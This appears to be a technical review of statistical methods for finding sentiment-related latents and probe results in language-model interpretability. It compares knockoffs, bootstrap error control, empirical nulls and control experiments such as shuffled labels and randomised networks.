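Enkhbayar studied an autoencoder with 32,768 latents at one layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. To estimate the correlations reliably, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The study drew the copies of these latents from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances, and predicted the labels using a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

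At q = 0.10, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents, about 25% of the 512. Under the counting rule, at most 11 latents can have had statistics of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and that three-quarters are noise or spurious correlation.

### How strong is the evidence for the 129 latents?

The FDR guarantee holds only if the copies have the right distribution, and a normal model describes sparse activations poorly. The latent with the third-highest statistic was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. Its activation is exactly zero on the rest, whereas a normal copy is almost never zero and is often negative. The method avoids assuming normality only if the researcher already knows the latents' distribution, although Enkhbayar describes it as making no such assumption.

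The mismatch can create false discoveries. Suppose sentiment depends on whether latent A is active at all, and latent B is active exactly when A is. B adds no information once A is known. But the logistic regression uses the strength of A's activation, so B can improve its predictions by indicating whether A is active. A normally distributed copy of B matches B's correlations with the other latents but indicates less clearly whether A is active. B would tend to beat its copy, so the method could report B.

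The copies may also be too similar to the originals. Enkhbayar's construction uses a single constant to separate every latent from its copy, and this constant can't exceed twice the smallest latent variance. If one latent's variance is 100 times the smallest, its correlation with its copy is at least 0.98. This similarity makes real effects harder to find, so failing to select a latent is weak evidence that it carries no information. Of the 383 unselected latents, 203 had positive statistics and at most 180 had negative ones, a slight imbalance that suggests some of them may be informative too.

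Enkhbayar supports the result with the separation between selected and unselected latents, but the same statistic was used to define the groups and to measure their separation. The average statistic of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute statistic of the others, and the standardised difference between the groups, Cohen's d, was 1.79. Splitting 512 random draws from a normal distribution into the top quarter and the rest would give a ratio of about 2 and a Cohen's d of about 2.7, so a Cohen's d of 1.79 is not evidence of real effects.

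The reported accuracy of 77.4% is also hard to interpret. According to the text, the classifier used all 512 latents and their copies, but according to a figure caption it used only the selected latents. Either way, the accuracy was measured on the training sentences. An unpenalised linear classifier with 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 training sentences right, although the penalty would lower this figure. Accuracy on new sentences would have been more informative.

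Enkhbayar describes the latents with the most negative statistics as actively misleading. In knockoff theory, however, latents with no effect produce large negative values by chance, and the method relies on these values to count false discoveries. The analysis also used only one random seed, so it doesn't show how many of the 129 latents would reappear with a new set of copies. Enkhbayar didn't plant effects of known size to check how many discoveries were false. The study shows how researchers could apply knockoffs to latents, but it gives little reason to trust the 10% figure.

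A z-score tests whether a latent's average activation differs between positive and negative reviews, whereas knockoffs, even exact ones, test whether the latent adds information about sentiment once the other latents are known. If two latents are always active together at the same strength, both may have large z-scores, yet neither adds information once the other is known. A latent that tracks review length may have a z-score near zero but still help predict sentiment, for example by distinguishing a short enthusiastic review from a long one that contains several positive words. The two methods can therefore select very different latents without either being wrong.

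### Testing thousands of text features together

Carlson tests the average differences themselves and accounts for their correlation. The method passes each text through a language model with an existing sparse autoencoder and records which latents were active anywhere in the text. Recording only presence or absence prevents a few very strong activations from dominating a test. The method drops latents that were never active in the sample.

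The method limits the probability of k or more false discoveries to 5%. With k = 1, it has the same aim as the Bonferroni correction. Allowing a few errors gives more power. If 5,420 tests were independent, raising k from 1 to 5 would lower the z-score cutoff from about 4.4 to about 3.6.

To find the right cutoff for correlated latents, Carlson uses a bootstrap, which imitates the random variation between samples. Let Xᵢⱼ be the contribution of text i to the difference for latent j, and X̄ⱼ its average over the n texts. The computer draws a standard normal number ξᵢ for each text and calculates

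Sⱼ = (1/√n) Σ ξᵢ(Xᵢⱼ − X̄ⱼ), summed over the texts.

Every latent uses the same ξᵢ for text i, so the simulated differences have the same correlations as the real ones. Each run of the simulation gives a k-th largest absolute value of Sⱼ, and the cutoff is the 95th percentile of these values over many runs. If at least k latents exceed the cutoff, further rounds of testing can lower it.

Carlson applied the method to text from four published experiments. In the first, people read an explanation of inflation and, a day later, described its causes in their own words.

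| Experiment | Texts | Latents tested | Discoveries, k = 5 | Discoveries, k = 1 | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views on inflation after an expert explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 162 | 106 | 97 |
| Views on inflation after a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Guesses about why somebody opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 15 | 5 | not given |
| Work emails with or without access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 128 | not given | not given |

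Accounting for correlation added only nine discoveries to Bonferroni's 97 in the first experiment and none in the second. Most of the gain came from allowing up to four false discoveries. Four errors would be about 2% of the list of 162 but 24% of the list of 17. Many discoveries were also near-duplicates, so the 162 latents represent fewer separate findings.

Some results matched what the original researchers had found by hand. The explanation in the first experiment was pent-up demand after the pandemic. The researchers' category for that explanation became more common by 37.8 percentage points, and a latent for words such as "consumer", "demand" and "spending" increased by nearly as much.

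The bootstrap doesn't require independence or exchangeability, but its guarantee holds only in large samples. For p latents and n texts, the proof requires log⁵(pn)/n to approach zero. In the email study, with 138 emails, this quantity is about 3,300, so the theorem gives little assurance there, although the condition may be stricter than necessary. Carlson recommends checking the method with randomly assigned fake treatments. In the police experiment, these checks supported even very large values of k.

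The bootstrap describes variation over repeated samples, whereas an empirical null estimates the distortion in the screen at hand. When latents share a strong factor, false discoveries come in large groups, so the bootstrap cutoff for k = 5 has to be strict enough for the samples where these groups occur. An empirical null could in principle use a lower cutoff in a sample with a narrow histogram.

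### Has anyone fitted an empirical null to latents?

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that applied Efron's empirical null, local false discovery rates or factor adjustment to z-scores from latents, neurons or probes. FDFI, Guo and colleagues' method for finding latents, comes close to factor adjustment. It converts the activations into uncorrelated coordinates, measures each coordinate's importance and translates the results back to latents. Guo and colleagues then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.05 to p-values from the theoretical null.

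Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) searched TabPFN, a model for tables of data, for neurons that respond to a particular medical diagnosis. For each diagnosis, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by strength of association and used these associations as the reference distribution. A neuron's p-value is the share of neurons with an association at least as strong.

This test treats every neuron as a no-effect case, including any that really track the diagnosis. The strongest neuron always has a p-value of 1/2,304, however strong or weak its association is. The correction then multiplies the p-value by twice the number of neuron–diagnosis pairs, so the test can never give a significant result. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance effectively depends on their second measure, how concentrated a neuron's associations are on one diagnosis. By that measure, the best neuron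 was significant in two of four prediction tasks.

Their p-values also assume that associations are independent and identically distributed across neurons. They list this as a limitation, because neurons belong to connected layers and diagnoses to a hierarchy. cashr would allow correlation but would still need exchangeable noise and z-scores that are each normally distributed. A researcher would have to remove or regroup rarely active latents before using it.

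### Association and intervention

An association screen can't show whether the model uses the latents identified by the screen, even with the right null and no false discoveries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes three claims about a latent, which need separate tests: that it predicts sentiment, that changing it can steer the sentiment of the model's text, and that the model relies on it when judging sentiment.

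Guo and colleagues compared association with intervention in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one autoencoder per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. The researchers switched off one latent at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. They also predicted this change in two ways. The probe-based prediction used the association between the latent's direction and the answer's log-probability across prompts. The other used the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in activations.

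The gradient predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% mainly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It used activations only at the last prompt position, so it predicted no change for any latent inactive there. Among latent–task pairs where both methods predicted more than a negligible change, their average predictions had the same sign in about two-thirds.

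Probes that averaged over all positions rarely had this problem, but they still overestimated the effects and often had the wrong sign compared with the gradient. One reason is that probing doesn't reveal which of two associated features the model uses. If two features always vary together and the model's output depends only on the second, a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, even though changing the first alone doesn't change the output.

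Even though the latents that FDFI selected had passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the gradient gave an effect for a typical one that was only 3 to 5% as large as the probe's coefficient implied. Guo and colleagues also changed each selected latent's activation directly to find which had the largest effect. For small changes, the gradient identified that latent in all 28 combinations of model and task, while the FDFI statistic identified it in four, about as many as random choice would. For changes as large as the latent's maximum activation, the gradient identified it in 16 combinations and the FDFI statistic in three.

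Association tests remain useful for finding candidates. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents by association on one part of the data, tests the best candidates on another part against matched controls, and calls a latent causal only if it also passes intervention tests. A valid null matters in the first two steps because it limits how many chance associations go on to the intervention tests.

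Intervention tests need a valid null too. If a researcher switches off 10,000 latents one by one, some of the estimated effects will look large by chance. The z-scores can also be correlated, as in an association screen, because the latents are tested on the same prompts and the choice of prompts affects many estimates at once.

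## Control experiments that show what no effect looks like

AI researchers can often rerun a whole screen with scrambled labels, with randomised model weights or with a model compared against itself. This is close to removing a disease from a patient and measuring the same tissue again, which geneticists can't do. Such a control shows directly what z-scores look like without the effect, whereas researchers who fit a null have to infer this from a histogram that may contain real effects.

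### Shuffled labels

In the sentiment screen, a shuffle reassigns the 500 positive and 500 negative labels to the 1,000 reviews at random. Each review keeps all 10,000 of its activations, so two latents that respond to long texts stay correlated, but any link with sentiment disappears. The researcher then recalculates every z-score, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run again.

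One shuffle gives one complete no-effect histogram, with its own chance imbalance in review length. To measure how much the histogram varies, the researcher can repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and calculate Efron's dispersion variable each time:

A = (mean of z² − 1)/√2.

The standard deviation of A across the shuffles estimates α, the root-mean-square correlation. In the example with loadings of 0.4 and −0.4, α is 0.16, and 1,000 shuffles would estimate it to within about 0.01. Nine in ten histograms would have a standard deviation between 0.92 and 1.21.

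The real screen in that example had u = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.22. About 46 of the 1,000 shuffles would give a histogram at least that wide. The standard formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds 1 to both the count and the number of shuffles before dividing, which gives a p-value of 47/1,001, or 0.047. The real histogram is therefore unusually wide, but correlation could have produced it.

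*p-Value Histograms* (Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert, 2018) applied this approach to gene data. One experiment on 536 genes had a spike of p-values near 0.9, which would have indicated a fault if the genes were independent. But α was 0.75, and 1,000 shuffles often produced spikes just as tall. In a study of 201 mouse genes, 27 p-values were below 0.05. If the tests were independent, only 5% of screens would have more than 15 p-values below 0.05, and shuffling raised that limit to 19.4. Correlation alone was therefore unlikely to explain the 27, although no single gene was significant after correction.

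Pooling the 10 million z-scores from all the shuffles into one reference histogram hides the effect of correlation. Each latent's z-scores have a standard deviation of about 1 across the shuffles, so the pooled histogram is practically the standard normal however strong the correlation is. Efron's permutations of the breast cancer data had the same problem.

The shuffles that resemble the real screen near zero are a better guide than the pooled histogram. With u = 2, about 5,600 of 10,000 no-effect z-scores lie between −1 and 1, compared with 6,827 under the theoretical null. About 20 of the 1,000 shuffles would come within 150 of that 5,600 count, and these would average about 160 z-scores above 2.5 each, whereas the pooled histogram predicts only 62.

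This matching tends to overestimate false alarms, because real effects also reduce the number of z-scores in the centre. Suppose u = 1 and 5% of the latents have real effects with a standard deviation of 3. The matched shuffles would then give an estimate of about 73 false alarms above 2.5, when the true number is about 56.

If the researcher suspects a particular factor, such as length, it is better to use only shuffles with nearly the same difference in average length as the real classes, or with the opposite difference and the signs of the z-scores reversed. Averaging a latent's z-score over 20 such shuffles estimates how far the length imbalance shifts it, with a standard error of about 0.2. This gives each latent its own null, which a single histogram can't do.

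Calculating a separate p-value for each latent from its own 1,000 shuffles works less well. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.10 would report either none of the 10,000 latents or at least 100.

Strong real effects can also distort the results from shuffled labels, because two random groups will differ by chance in how many truly positive reviews they contain. Comparing random halves of the positive reviews avoids this, since both groups then have the same sentiment.

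Shuffling the labels detects distortion from correlated latents and reveals latents whose z-scores are odd because they are rarely active. It does not detect confounders, such as a formatting difference between two websites, because it also breaks their link with the labels. A confounder therefore gives the real histogram many more large z-scores than the shuffled ones. Breheny and colleagues warn that this wider histogram looks like the result of a successful experiment.

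### Reviews and prompts that come in groups

A shuffle is a fair comparison only if, without a real effect, any label could equally well have gone with any review. In the earlier example with five reviews per film, shuffling the labels of single reviews ignores which reviews belong to the same film. The resulting z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, which hides that the standard errors are too small. Shuffling the labels of whole films instead gives z-scores with the true no-effect standard deviation of about 1.5.

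Researchers should shuffle labels only within groups when each group contains both labels but in different proportions. Suppose 80% of the reviews from one website are positive, but only 20% of those from another. Shuffling separately within each website preserves these percentages, so a latent that responds only to the websites' formatting has about the same large z-score in the shuffles as in the real data. This shows that the z-score isn't evidence of a sentiment effect. The method works only for confounders that the researcher has recorded, and it can't be used if each website has only positive or only negative reviews, because shuffling within websites then changes nothing.

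Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a control of this kind. They copied a language model's internal state at each token of its step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was then correct. Linear probes predicted this label with an average score of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

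States early in the reasoning recover more often, so the probes might have learned only to recognise a state's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result. But the shuffle also moved labels between questions, so it can't rule out that the original probes partly recognised easy questions, which may have more recovering states.

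Paired prompts, such as a positive and a negative version of the same sentence, need a different kind of shuffle, in which the researcher randomly reverses the sign of each pair's difference. Breheny and colleagues note that very small samples rule out shuffling. Three pairs allow only four distinct arrangements and two groups of three allow ten, while two groups of ten allow 92,378.

### The same model twice

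For benchmark comparisons, the simplest control is to run one model twice with different sampling seeds and test the difference on every benchmark, since all the true differences are zero. Wang points out that repeated sampling measures prediction noise directly but can't measure data noise, because the questions stay the same. Wang's significance thresholds for HumanEval imply that two runs of a typical model, with one answer per question, would differ by at least 7 or 8 percentage points about one time in 20.

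Over 200 benchmarks, the z-scores from such a comparison should have a standard deviation of 1, give or take about 0.05. A value of 1.2 would suggest a fault, such as a time limit that cut off long answers in only one of the runs. A value far below 1 might mean that the software reused stored answers. If the real screen compares many models with one reference, the control should compare many runs with one reference run. This reproduces the part of the correlation that comes from the reference's prediction noise.

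The control doesn't detect anything that cancels when a researcher compares a model with itself. Model A may do better than model B on all ten questions about one passage, but that shared advantage cancels when model A is compared with itself. The z-scores would therefore look correct even if the researcher had forgotten to allow for clusters of questions. A judge's bias towards its own model family also cancels, because it raises the scores of both runs equally. The control also misses noise from training unless the researcher trains the model again with a new seed.

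### Untrained networks and random latents

Researchers can test whether a result depends on what a model has learned by repeating the analysis on a copy with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared BERT with 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies.

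A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The control model kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers predicted location better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so training had added information about location.

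A random network still passes on information about the words in a text, and reviews that contain "terrible" are mostly negative. Its latents can therefore have real differences between positive and negative reviews. Their z-scores show how many discoveries a screen can make on an untrained model, but not what noise looks like.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, then measured how well each description predicted which tokens activated the latent. The random versions did relatively worse in the smaller models, but in the largest model their scores overlapped with those of the trained version. When random noise replaced the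 embeddings, the scores fell almost to chance.

However, the latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a readable description is weak evidence of a learned feature, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

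*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from a random start. One test used the latent with the largest mean difference between two classes to predict the class. The restricted autoencoders reached an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on latent descriptions, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing specific facts in the model's output.

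The restricted autoencoder that came closest overall still had considerable room to learn, because each latent's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. With the directions fixed, the editing score dropped to about 0.6, although the best single latent could still match the fully trained accuracy of 0.70.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The chance lies in which directions the autoencoder happened to get, so the association would persist in new reviews. Shuffling labels can't detect such a match, which makes a random-autoencoder baseline a useful additional control.

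Random baselines also catch some confounders, such as a formatting difference, because a random network can respond to them too. They miss confounders that only a trained network can detect, such as a subtle difference in writing style. The latents of the two networks don't correspond, so a researcher can compare the number of discoveries but can't say which latents depend on training.

### Probes trained on meaningless labels

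A flexible probe can memorise the right answer for each word, even if the model's activations contain nothing useful beyond the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every distinct word a random part of speech and training probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They called the gap between accuracy on real and random labels the probe's selectivity.

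| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

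Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the random task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the random task gives it the same label in every sentence, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a practical problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. A high score on random labels may reflect how easily word identity can be read from the activations, as well as how good the probe is at memorising.

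Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea by giving each position in the reasoning one random label. Probes scored 0.62 and 0.60 on these labels, so the states contained some information about their position. This kind of control detects when a probe succeeds by recognising words or positions. It doesn't detect confounders linked to the real label, and a single set of random labels doesn't show how much the scores vary by chance.

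### Planted effects

None of these controls measures how many real effects a method finds. To measure that, a researcher can add known effects to shuffled data and count the true and false discoveries, as Sun and Stephens did with the liver samples. Adding the same effects to the narrowest and widest shuffles would show whether cashr, locfdr or the matched shuffles control false discoveries better than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in both cases.

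Adding numbers to z-scores is an easy way to plant effects, but it ignores the sparsity of latents. Changing the activations is more realistic. Suppose a latent is equally active on 50 reviews from each shuffled class and inactive on the rest. Moving 14 of its activations from the negative class to the positive one produces a z-score of about 3. This keeps the latent's overall activity the same, though it slightly weakens its correlations with other latents. It is worth planting effects mainly in latents with large loadings as well as at random, because a method that assumes exchangeability may do well only when they are planted at random.

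Planting effects shows whether a method reports too many false discoveries or has too little power. It does not reveal confounders, and it tests the method only on the kinds of effects the researcher thought to plant.

Korznikov and colleagues planted features at an earlier stage to test the autoencoders themselves. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Even a perfectly calibrated screen can therefore miss a rare feature, because the autoencoder may have no latent for it.

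### An order of steps for 10,000 latents

A researcher could combine the controls for the sentiment screen as follows.

1. Before calculating any z-scores, set aside a second sample of reviews, preferably from other websites. Record the film, website and length of every review.
2. Remove latents that are active on too few reviews, using a limit chosen in advance. Calculate the z-scores with standard errors that allow for several reviews of the same film.
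3. Shuffle the labels 1,000 times, keeping films together. Each latent's z-scores should have a standard deviation close to 1 across the shuffles, with an estimation error of about 0.02. Remove or regroup latents that clearly fail this check.
4. Use the shuffles to estimate α and the normal range of histogram widths. Plant effects in some of them and choose the method that performs best.
5. Now look at the real histogram. If its centre is within the range of the shuffles, use the matching ones as the null. The estimated false discovery rate beyond a cutoff is their average count there divided by the real count.
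6. If the centre is wider than in nearly all the shuffles, chance correlation is an unlikely explanation. Check for confounders by shuffling within websites, and consider whether a large share of the latents have small real effects.
7. To claim that training produced the discoveries, repeat the screen on a randomised network and compare the number of discoveries.
8. Test the listed latents on the reserved reviews, in the direction found the first time. For a list of 100, Bonferroni's threshold is a z-score of about 3.3, compared with about 4.6 for the full screen. Check the length difference again, since a similar imbalance would make the same false alarms recur.

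A fitted null is most useful when these controls are impossible. Because locfdr and cashr work from summary statistics, a researcher can apply them to published results without access to the activations. They also work when there are too few samples to shuffle.

A fitted null can also account for distortions that shuffling removes. If an unrecorded confounder has made the centre of the z-score distribution wider than in any of the shuffles, a normal curve fitted to that centre can still pick out the latents that differ most from the majority. The fit doesn't show what caused the extra width, so the researcher still needs to test the selected latents on reviews from other websites.

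Shuffling could also provide the information about correlations that cashr lacks. A researcher can calculate cashr's noise coefficients (the second is A) in every shuffle, see how large each one usually gets, and set the penalties accordingly.
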